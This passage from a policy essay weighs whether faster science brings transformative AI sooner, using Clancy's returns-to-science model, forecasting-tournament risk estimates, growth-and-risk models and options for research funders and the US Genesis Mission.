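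Hardware research may also be too slow to matter. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and estimated that research there could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. The trend covers a short period, in which the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the estimate is right, new results in materials science will come too late to affect this milestone, and only outside work that companies can adopt within months, mainly on algorithms and data, could bring it forward. If a chip shortage stalls automation, progress will take longer, and materials research started now could still make a difference.

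## Weighing faster science against AI risk

If faster science makes AI arrive 55 days sooner, funders still have to weigh that against everything else science does for people. Clancy's report on biotechnology offers a way to do this. He left AI out because he thought company labs set its pace, but most of his method applies to AI too. His numbers changed between versions, so the figures below come from the 9 May 2024 version unless stated otherwise.

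### A world that skips a year of science

Clancy compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops for a year and then resumes at its old pace. The difference in total human welfare between the two is the value of a year of science.

Part of that value is income. Clancy assumes that new technology raises incomes by 1 percent a year, and that a pause in science would eventually reduce this growth by a quarter for one year, leaving people 0.25 percent poorer in every later year. The rest is health. He credits science with 56 percent of the rise in global life expectancy, which had been about a third of a year annually. For both gains, he allows 20 years for research to become technology in rich countries and another 54 years for that technology to reach the average person in the world.

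The harm from faster science could come much sooner. Clancy assumes that from perhaps around 2038, small groups will be able to engineer viruses deadlier than any natural one, raising everyone's annual risk of dying. He calls this period the "time of perils", and an extra year of science makes it start a year earlier.

He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the dangerous period begins, so an extra year of science means one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, and the parent loses two lifetimes of welfare. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the science. Clancy measures welfare on a scale where a healthy year is worth 2 units and a 1 percent rise in income adds about 0.01. On that scale, 0.25 percent more income adds 0.125 percent to the grandchild's lifetime welfare. Longer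 life adds another 0.261 percent. The parent is indifferent when

2 × added yearly risk of death = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a break-even risk of about 0.19 percent a year.

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone on Earth. It gives less weight to later years because Clancy puts a 2 percent chance each year on the world changing so much that past trends stop being useful. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that 2 percent. The model therefore already includes AI, but as an outside event whose timing science can't affect.

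He modeled health in two ways. In the simple version, a lost year of science slows population growth permanently. In the more realistic version, the number of births stays the same and medical gains shrink over time as lifespans approach a maximum of 120 years. The break-even risk is 0.15 percent a year in the simple version and 0.13 percent in the more realistic one.

### Two groups of forecasters

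Clancy estimated the size of the danger using a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions he needed, after the two groups had debated online. He converted their median answers into yearly risks.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, simple health model | 326 | 239 |
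| Return on science, realistic health model | 68 | 48 |
| Added yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better, simple model | 91,000 years | 472 years |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better, realistic model | 19,000 years | 95 years |

A return of 68 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 68 people who earn $50,000 a year. Without any new danger, the returns would be 331 and 69. In the last two rows, a "year" is a year of current world welfare, which is everyone now alive living for one year at today's standard.

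If we count only deaths, the benefits of faster science outweigh the risk under both forecasts. The experts' figure is equivalent to repeating the covid-19 deaths of 2021 every two and a half years, which is still less than a third of the break-even risk. But extinction would also destroy any future humanity might have had, and counting that loss can change the result. If that future is worth 1,000 years of current welfare, a pause is better under the experts' forecast, though carrying on is still better under the superforecasters' forecast.

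An earlier version of the report was more favourable to science. It had a break-even risk of 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year and a preferred return of 220, according to the summary in *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*. The preferred return is about 60 in the May 2024 version.

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers also estimated lower risks. Among experts, the best fifth of these predictors put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 32 percent. Participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. He also cites a 2014 report in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of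 their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened.

None of this is strong evidence. Knowing what other people think about extinction is different from knowing how likely it is. If 2.75 attacks had been the right expectation, chance would still produce one or none about a quarter of the time. The experts also weren't more pessimistic than the superforecasters about everything. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts gave a catastrophe from natural pathogens a median chance of 0.85 percent, slightly below the superforecasters' 1 percent.

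### When it is too late to delay the danger

An extra year of science may not bring the danger forward at all. The knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic could already be in published papers, with only AI needed to make it usable. In this "too late" case, Clancy finds that more science is always worthwhile, because it still makes people richer and healthier. Using the experts' estimate of the risk of death and the simple health model, the return rises from 239 to 305. It stays below 331 because some people die before they can benefit.

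Faster science might also shorten the dangerous period by producing defences. Researchers can change direction quickly in a crisis. For example, roughly 5 percent of new papers published after May 2020 were related to covid-19. But an ordinary year of progress probably wouldn't reduce the risk enough to make up for the dangerous period starting a year early. Clancy calculates that the extra science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent for as long as the danger lasts. A typical year of science reduces ordinary death rates by about 0.26 percent.

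He puts the chance that the experts are right at 25 percent. If they are, he gives a 50 percent chance that the danger can still be delayed, and a 50 percent chance that faster science can't reduce it. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He was reluctant to multiply this by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience. If we do it anyway, using the realistic health model, the expected loss outweighs the benefits once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of current welfare. This ignores any extinction risk that faster science removes in the other cases.

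The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had three experts evaluate the report. Two of the evaluations are *Evaluation 1 of "The Returns to Science"* (Hinge, 2024) and *Evaluation 3 of "The Returns to Science"* (Lewis, 2024). The Unjournal called the evaluation package one of its most in-depth in a comment on *Report on the Desirability of Science*. The package covers replication, the choice of economic and biological parameters, and the model's overall design, and it proposes extensions. Clancy (2024) replied that December in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "The Returns to Science"*. The May version of the report came out before the evaluations, so its figures don't reflect them.

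### The same comparison for AI

The calculation that follows is an illustration of the method and doesn't estimate AI risk. Let B be the benefit of an extra year of science and V the value of the long-run future, both in years of current world welfare. Let d be the number of years by which the extra science brings AI forward. Finally, let r be the loss in the chance of a good long-run outcome for each year that AI arrives earlier. Faster science is worth having if

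B > d × r × V

Suppose B = 0.2, V = 1,000 and d = 0.15, which is the 55 days from the growth-model example. If r is 0.1 percent, the loss from the earlier arrival is 0.15 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.15 years of welfare. This is less than the benefit of 0.2, so faster science is worth it. If r is 1 percent, the loss is 1.5 years, more than seven times the benefit. Faster science is worth it only if r is below about 0.13 percent.

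We can get a better value for B from Clancy's table. Each threshold in the last two rows is the value of the future at which the expected loss from extinction equals the benefit of a year of science, so multiplying a threshold by the yearly extinction risk gives that benefit. For the superforecasters, 19,000 × 0.00016 percent is 0.03 years in the realistic model, and 91,000 × 0.00016 percent is about 0.15 years in the simple model.

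Calculating the benefit in money gives nearly the same answer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy said the world spends about $360 billion a year on science and assumed that each dollar creates $70 of social value, or about $25 trillion in total. A dollar given to someone earning $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare, so $25 trillion is worth about 500 million units. That is about 0.03 of the 16 billion units that everyone alive has in a year. The $70 comes from the same model, so this checks only the arithmetic, not the assumptions. With the earlier version's return of $220 per dollar, B would be about 0.1.

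So the 0.2 in the example was generous. Clancy prefers the realistic model, which puts the ordinary benefit of an extra year of science at about eleven days of current world welfare. With a benefit that small, faster science does more harm than good even if r is only 0.1 percent. The table below gives the r at which benefit and harm are equal if V is 1,000.

| AI arrives sooner by | B = 0.03 | B = 0.15 | B = 0.2 |
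|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 55 days | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 202 days | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The rows cover nearly the whole range of science effects found so far, from the low estimate based on business productivity to the upper limit at threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The choice of row matters more than the choice between the two health models. If AI companies already have all the outside ideas they need, d is zero and faster science is worth having no matter how dangerous AI is, as in Clancy's "too late" case.

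### What a year of preparation is worth

Nobody has measured r, but forecasts of the total risk give some idea of its size. Clancy calculates that the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes other than engineered pathogens at 0.9 percent, while the tournament's experts put it at 5.1 percent. These figures include AI and other dangers, such as nuclear war. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from AI alone at one in ten.

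If we guess that one more year of preparation would remove a twentieth of the risk, r is about 0.05 percent for the superforecasters, 0.26 percent for the experts and 0.5 percent for Ord. With d at 55 days and B at 0.03, all three are above the break-even value of 0.02 percent, so faster science does more harm than good. Raising B to 0.15 lifts the break-even value above the superforecasters' figure but not the other two. People who trust different forecasters can therefore disagree about faster science even if they agree on everything else in the inequality.

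The share of risk that a year of preparation removes matters just as much, and it depends on what the preparation is. An across-the-board policy also speeds up safety research at universities. In the example, AI arrives 55 days sooner, but the world gains an extra year of outside science, some of it about making AI safe. If safety papers like these are what keep AI under control, the trade looks good and r could be negative.

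Other kinds of preparation need calendar time. Legislators have to draft laws, and companies have to learn how their latest models behave in use. More university research doesn't replace those 55 days. Yudkowsky's argument that safety insights build on one another supports the same conclusion. The most important thing to find out about r is probably how much useful safety work can speed up along with the rest of science.

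### Passing through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general reason why r might be negative. They first suppose that the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. A world that can build nuclear weapons but has no reliable way to deter their use is in danger for every year that it stays at that stage. The chance of surviving for good is

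chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

where total risk is the sum of all the yearly risks. A stage with a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.05 to the total if it lasts 50 years, and only 0.025 if progress is twice as fast and it lasts 25. The worst thing to do is to stop there, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe certain. Faster progress may raise the risk over the next few years and still lower the total. If the total is infinite anyway, a temporary speed-up changes nothing.

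This reasoning applies to AI if a safe AI would protect people from other dangers. Clancy uses Ord's estimates to derive an extinction risk of about 0.08 percent a year from causes other than AI. If AI would end that risk, each year of earlier arrival avoids 0.08 percentage points of risk, which we can subtract from r. For someone who agrees with Ord and accepts the guess of a twentieth, r drops only from 0.5 to 0.42 percent. But r becomes negative if a year of preparation reduces AI risk by less than 0.08 points. The superforecasters' figure of 0.05 is below that threshold, but people who see little danger in AI tend to see little danger elsewhere, so they would probably subtract less than 0.08.

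The result also depends on whether the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology or from the step up to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the second kind transition risk, and one of their examples is building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. They assume that the yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If the speed doubles, the yearly risk is multiplied by 2^ζ but the step takes half as long, so the total risk of the step is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 1, speed has no direct effect on the total. With ζ = 2, the total doubles, because developers try several dangerous things at once and can't learn from the first before starting the next.

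Whether faster technological growth makes survival more or less likely can depend on policy. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with ideal policy, a richer society has more to lose and gains less from extra consumption, so it gives up more consumption for safety. Expecting fast growth makes survival even more valuable. But they also give an example where safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. The yearly risk in that example is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)^2, where t is time in years. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

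AI policy is somewhere between these cases. Governments do react to more capable models, but legislation can take years. The argument for acceleration is convincing for dangers, such as nuclear weapons, that last as long as a stage of technology does. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say acceleration has an ambiguous effect on the danger of building a powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. For that danger, a positive r seems more likely to me than a negative one only if preparation takes calendar time.

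### Whether arriving sooner is good in itself

The inequality leaves out the possible benefit of people getting a better world 55 days earlier if AI goes well. *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) examines the usual argument that more progress should be very valuable because it has historically improved people's lives and made society better at coping with challenges. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questions whether this holds over the very long run. He argues that growth will eventually reach its limits, and that faster growth changes when people get there more than how good life is afterwards.

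Ord later pointed out that the value of advancing progress depends heavily on how humanity ends. Suppose AI makes the world ten times as rich, which in Clancy's units means about 2.2 times the current welfare per person. If something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, fixes the date of the end, reaching that level 0.15 years sooner replaces 0.15 years at today's level with 0.15 years at the higher one, a gain of 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 years of current welfare. If faster progress also brings the end forward by 0.15 years, humanity loses that much time at today's level, a change of −0.15 years of current welfare.

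Either figure is at least five times the 0.03 that Clancy's preferred model gives for all the ordinary benefits of a year of science. Adding 0.18 to 0.03 gives 0.21, so the original B of 0.2 is reasonable for someone who expects AI to go well and the end date to stay fixed. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.03 makes B negative, so faster science is a bad idea even if r is zero.

People alive today have a more direct interest in AI arriving early. At the death rate Clancy uses, about 60 million people die each year, or 9 million in 55 days. If a safe AI quickly cured most diseases and gave those 9 million people another 40 years each, the gain would be worth about 0.045 years of current world welfare, whatever happens in the distant future. That is more than all of B in the realistic model.

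### The dispute over discounting

Clancy calculated thresholds for V and let readers choose a value. He also converted the thresholds into discount rates, the percentage by which welfare counts for less with each year of delay. With a constant population and incomes growing by 1 percent a year, a future worth 95 years of current welfare corresponds to a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and one worth 19,000 years corresponds to 0.05 percent. By the same formula, the V of 1,000 used above implies a rate of about 0.28 percent.

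A commenter on *Report on the Desirability of Science* objected strongly to this use of discounting. At 1 percent a year, welfare 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10^-43 times as much as welfare today. By that logic, the commenter argued, people 10,000 years ago should have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for modern civilisation never existing. The commenter also thought a future worth 100,000 years was easy to imagine, since a century would be enough if people settled space and the population grew a thousandfold.

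Others replied that a discount rate can stand for ignorance. Nobody 10,000 years ago could have known how to protect us, and we know just as little about the year 12,000. A constant yearly chance of extinction would also justify a constant rate. The critic answered that extinction is a special case, because we can be fairly confident it would affect welfare for a very long time. A rate that falls from 1 percent over the next few years to 0.01 percent over thousands of years would fit our ignorance better. Another commenter noted that the argument about space assumes that a population a thousand times larger is a thousand times more valuable, which many philosophers don't accept.

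The critics are right about extinction, but their objection doesn't apply to Clancy's thresholds, which don't discount V. The 2 percent a year in the main model is the chance that today's science stops making a predictable difference, not a claim that future people matter less.

That distinction matters more than the discount rate itself. Suppose the income gain from an extra year of science lasts as long as humanity does, and we discount it and V at the same rate, leaving out the health gain and population growth. At a discount rate of 2 percent, B is 0.014 and V is 62. At 0.2 percent, B is 0.54 and V is 1,750. With d at 0.15, the break-even r rises only from 0.15 to 0.2 percent. But if the gain from science fades at 2 percent a year while we discount the future at 0.2 percent, the break-even r is 0.005 percent. A low discount rate therefore counts against faster science only if the consequences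 of AI last much longer than the benefits of the science.

### If AI soon does most of the research

The effects of a good or bad transition to advanced AI may well last longer than the benefits of faster science. If AI systems take over research, they will probably find within a few years much of what an extra year of human science would have found. The benefit of that extra year ends at that point, while the effects of the transition continue.

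Clancy's figure of 2 percent for the yearly chance that the world stops following past trends now looks low. He based the AI part of it on a 2023 contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. At 2 percent a year, there is a 22 percent chance that the world still follows past trends after 74 years, when he expects today's science to benefit the average person. At 5 percent a year, which puts the median date of the change about 14 years away, that chance is 2 percent, and the income benefit is about a twenty-sixth of what it is at 2 percent a year. If the health benefit shrinks as much, B falls from 0.03 to roughly 0.001. With d at 0.15 and V at 1,000, the break-even r is then below 0.001 percent.

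The 74-year lag explains most of that fall. If new technology reached everyone within 20 years, as Clancy assumes for rich countries, the income benefit at 5 percent a year would still be about three-fifths of its original size. Some research, such as vaccine research during a pandemic, also brings benefits sooner.

An early AI date also reduces d, but by much less. If AI is three years away, the extra year of science in the earlier example would still bring it forward by about 31 days, and almost no one would have become richer or healthier from that research by the time AI arrived.

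## What research funders can do

Funders can decide programme by programme whether to support faster science, because some programmes affect AI much more than others. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that if his report had found that science did more harm than good, Open Philanthropy would not have paid anyone to obstruct research. He said it could have funded only certain kinds of science, or moved the money to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare.

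The table starts with the options that touch AI least directly.

| Option | Main route to AI | Evidence for that route |
|---|---|---|
| Better peer review, easier immigration | All five, especially ideas and people | Good for patents and productivity, none for AI capability |
| Chip science | Cheaper computing | Strong that cheaper chips help AI, weak on how much public research adds |
| Computing time for universities | Algorithms | Counts and histories of methods, but no causal estimate |
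| Safety and defensive research | Algorithms, if a safety method also makes models more useful | A few examples |
| Limits on publication | Algorithms | Companies use academic papers, but nobody has measured the effect of withholding them |
| Export controls on chips | Computing power | Good for the country that loses access, weak for AI worldwide |

### Faster science in every field

Measures that speed up all fields can affect AI differently. Better peer review changes which projects get money, and the results take years to appear. Easier immigration can have an effect within months, because a programmer who gets a visa may go straight to an AI company. But if she would otherwise have done similar work abroad, her move adds little to AI progress worldwide. A funder worried about AI should therefore examine immigration more closely than peer review.

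The case for such measures depends on getting a lot of science for little money. In an example with invented numbers, Clancy told 80,000 Hours that $1 billion a year might make the world's $360 billion of research 10 percent more effective. That would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year, or roughly 2,500 times the cost. A 3 percent improvement would return about 750 times the cost. A commenter on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* noted that Open Philanthropy's global health grants had historically needed a return of about 1,000 times the cost. By that standard, other grants would be a better use of the money than a 3 percent improvement in science, even if AI carried no risk.

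Funders could also pick fields that do a lot of good and have little to do with AI. About half of the benefit of science in Clancy's model comes from better health. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Clancy doubts that anyone can predict far ahead where research will lead. Teflon, for example, came out of work on refrigeration, and the Manhattan Project used it in seals. But funders only need to judge which research is less likely to speed up AI, and a malaria vaccine is clearly less likely to do so than a new material for chips.

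### Chips, data and university computing

Chip science is a poor choice for a funder who wants the benefits of science without faster AI. In the 55-day example, speeding up chip science alone would produce all 24 days that come from hardware, but only a small part of the gains in health and income. The main counterargument is that, because of the research lag, new materials may reach data centres too late to affect when advanced AI arrives.

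Computing time for universities could have an effect much sooner, since companies have adopted some university methods within a year. It is also easier to steer, because whoever runs a shared computing centre already decides which projects get time, while an immigration law can't sort researchers by project. They could reserve some time for safety research or turn down projects whose only aim is cheaper training. Many cases would still be hard, because a method that makes training cheaper also lets a small safety group run more experiments.

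IFP also wants public agencies to release scientific data that now sits on hard drives in government offices and universities. It cites estimates that the world generates over a million times as much data each year as the Internet Archive makes public, though it accepts that much of this data could be useless for training AI. Patel and Han measured large gains from better data, but those gains came mostly from filtering web pages. Laboratory measurements would probably help AI more with chemistry or biology than with programming, and a funder could choose data sets accordingly.

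### Safety and defensive research

Funding for AI safety is the option most likely to reduce the harm from an early arrival. IFP estimates that safety research makes up around 2 percent of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today does more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If that is right, a funder can't fully make up for 55 lost days by spending more later.

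Safety research can speed up AI progress too. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, which OpenAI later used to make its chatbots more helpful. That made the products more attractive, and product revenue pays for more computing power. Nobody has estimated how much sooner AI capabilities arrived as a result.

Some researchers would rather build defences against what AI makes possible. Whether this works depends on how quickly people can deploy them. In IFP's view, AI that finds security holes in software can help defenders about as quickly as attackers, so paying for better defences may be enough. Vaccines and germ-killing lamps take much longer to deploy than a bad pandemic takes to spread, so IFP also wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers.

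Defences against AI can backfire. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) warns that devices connecting brains to computers, which some people hope will help against a hostile AI, may also give people new ways to do harm. He thinks the main danger is how much power AI confers, and that an obedient AI in the wrong hands could be as destructive as one that nobody controls.

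### Can useful and harmful research be kept apart?

Choosing fields by risk only works if the risky research stays separate from the rest. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had advised the US military on nuclear weapons, thought it would not stay separate. He was writing about dangers such as nuclear war and deliberate changes to the climate. Fabius Maximus' blog post *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints much of the essay, including the main argument, with comments.

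Von Neumann argued that useful techniques are too closely related to harmful ones for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He cited military secrecy, which in his experience kept secret science apart from open science for perhaps five years. He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within about ten years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because a country that broke it would gain a military advantage. He thought only an authority strong enough to settle international conflicts in general could enforce it.

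The history of AI methods supports his first point. Byte-pair encoding, one of the seven university methods in Barnett's catalogue, began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and researchers adapted it in 2015 to help translate rare words. A censor would have had no reason to stop either step. IFP also points out that the Transformer grew out of Google's efforts to improve its search results.

Von Neumann's dates are less discouraging if advanced AI is close. Five years of secrecy starting now would last past mid-2028, the date Kokotajlo gives for fully automated coding. Von Neumann accepted that gaining even a few years could matter for military secrets, but he thought the dangers he was discussing needed a lasting separation. With AI, a few years could be enough if people used them to learn how to control it. His argument is therefore much stronger against permanent bans than against a temporary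 delay.

IFP cites nuclear weapons as a case where restriction worked better than expected. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only France and China developed them in those years, and four more countries have since. But a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large supply of advanced chips, so the nuclear example supports controlling chips more than controlling papers.

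Chip controls mainly change who gets powerful AI first. DeepSeek had to work with weaker chips, while the leading American companies kept full access to the best ones. IFP strongly supports the controls as a way to slow China, but says they can't preserve the American lead forever. If the danger comes from the first company to build a certain kind of AI, and that company is American, the controls do little to delay that company and could even help it by leaving more chips for American buyers.

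Limits on publication look even weaker. Companies already keep many of their own methods secret, so a rule for universities would remove only the universities' contribution. In the 55-day example, that is at most 31 days for each year of research withheld. The rule would also hide safety research unless it included exceptions, and other researchers might soon find the same methods.

Nielsen would suppress research outright only in extreme cases. He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. People can prepare for some of these, for example by building up immunity to a germ. If no defence were possible, he thinks the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science leading to the recipe. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible. Ordinary work on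 algorithms or chips falls far short of that standard.

*Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a forum post sharing his essay, disagrees with his apparent view that steering technology is doomed. Steering can help if funders get some defences built before the dangers they are meant to stop, even if safe and dangerous research can't be permanently separated.

### Two separate efforts or one

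Clancy prefers not to steer science much. In *Report on the Desirability of Science*, he proposes that reformers speed up science and reduce the risks of new technology in parallel, "without worrying too much about their interaction", though he allows for rare exceptions. He reasons that faster science is very unlikely to be harmful overall, and that the risks are big enough to deserve attention of their own.

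A commenter who mostly liked this policy replied that a side effect can outweigh the main goal. The commenter took Clancy's report as evidence that this isn't the case for biological risk, but had not tried to estimate what Clancy's model would predict for AI. The commenter compared the problem to having a career that involves a lot of flying. Someone who cares about the climate can keep flying if their donations to clean energy prevent more damage than the flights cause, but it is better to fly less if the flights do more damage than they could ever prevent.

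We can apply this test to Clancy's hypothetical programme, which makes science 10 percent more effective. In the 55-day example, each year of the programme brings AI forward by about five and a half days. If each year of earlier arrival lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 percentage points, the figure derived earlier from Ord's estimate of the risk, then each year of the programme lowers that chance by about 0.0075 percentage points. Safety grants would make up for this if they removed 1/1,300 of the total risk. That seems achievable for a large safety programme, though nobody has measured how much risk such grants remove.

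So the parallel approach passes the commenter's test on these numbers, but this doesn't show the science programme is worth having. A funder who would have made the safety grants anyway can't count them in favour of the science grants. The science money could also be spent on other things, including more safety research. The parallel approach makes most sense when steering would be hard and gain little, as with peer review. It makes less sense for chip science or university computing, where a funder can see the link to AI and choose between projects. I would count those two among Clancy's exceptions.

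### What funders and governments do now

Coefficient Giving funds both scientific progress and AI safety. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions. It has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Its announcement of these plans includes no view on whether science speeds up AI. Clancy gave his view in a report while he worked there, but he described its conclusions as his own.

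IFP's main proposals are in *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects. The essay argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters as much as which ones arrive, and that the United States should speed up the beneficial and defensive ones. The projects include automated checks of published studies, early detection of new germs, and AI that rewrites insecure software. IFP also wants research agencies to give large grants to whole institutions and to make some smaller grants much faster.

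*Preparing for Launch* criticises the original idea of steering technology by risk for ignoring the harm of delaying good inventions. It argues that releasing scientific data would bring beneficial AI capabilities sooner, which is the closest it comes to claiming that faster science in general speeds up AI.

The US government has gone further with the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump set it up in November 2025 with an executive order, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order brings together national laboratories, universities and companies "to achieve dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Faster AI is therefore an explicit aim, although the order contains no general claim about how science affects AI. It calls for computers that can train large models and lists semiconductors among its priority fields.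 It also requires cybersecurity measures and checks on outside partners, but doesn't mention dangers from advanced AI itself.

Several of the programme's goals could help AI through hardware and energy. The Department of Energy, which leads the programme, wants to advance next-generation microelectronics. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* lists building better data centres faster among the programme's aims. The department also gives demand from AI data centres as a reason to make nuclear power cheaper, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*.

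Most of the individual projects are further from AI. In October 2026 the government announced 12 awards worth $159 million, part of a first-year total of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Their subjects include fusion, enzymes and rare-earth metals. One project will use AI to quickly design chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Data centres don't need such chips, but the design methods might also work for AI chips.

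It is also unclear how much of this is extra science. Scientific American reported that the order came during large cuts to federal research grants and set no budget. By July 2026, the Genesis Mission had become a $5 billion effort with money from several agencies (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Darío Gil, who leads it, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If some of the money did come from other research, the programme would change which science people do more than how much.

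The official goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. If all the world's science met that goal at a steady rate, the first three years would add about a third of an extra year of science. With no research lag, that would bring AI forward by about 18 days in the 55-day example. Ten years would add about 4.4 extra years and bring AI forward by around eight months. The goal covers only American research, so the real effect would be smaller unless the programme's computers and data helped AI companies directly.
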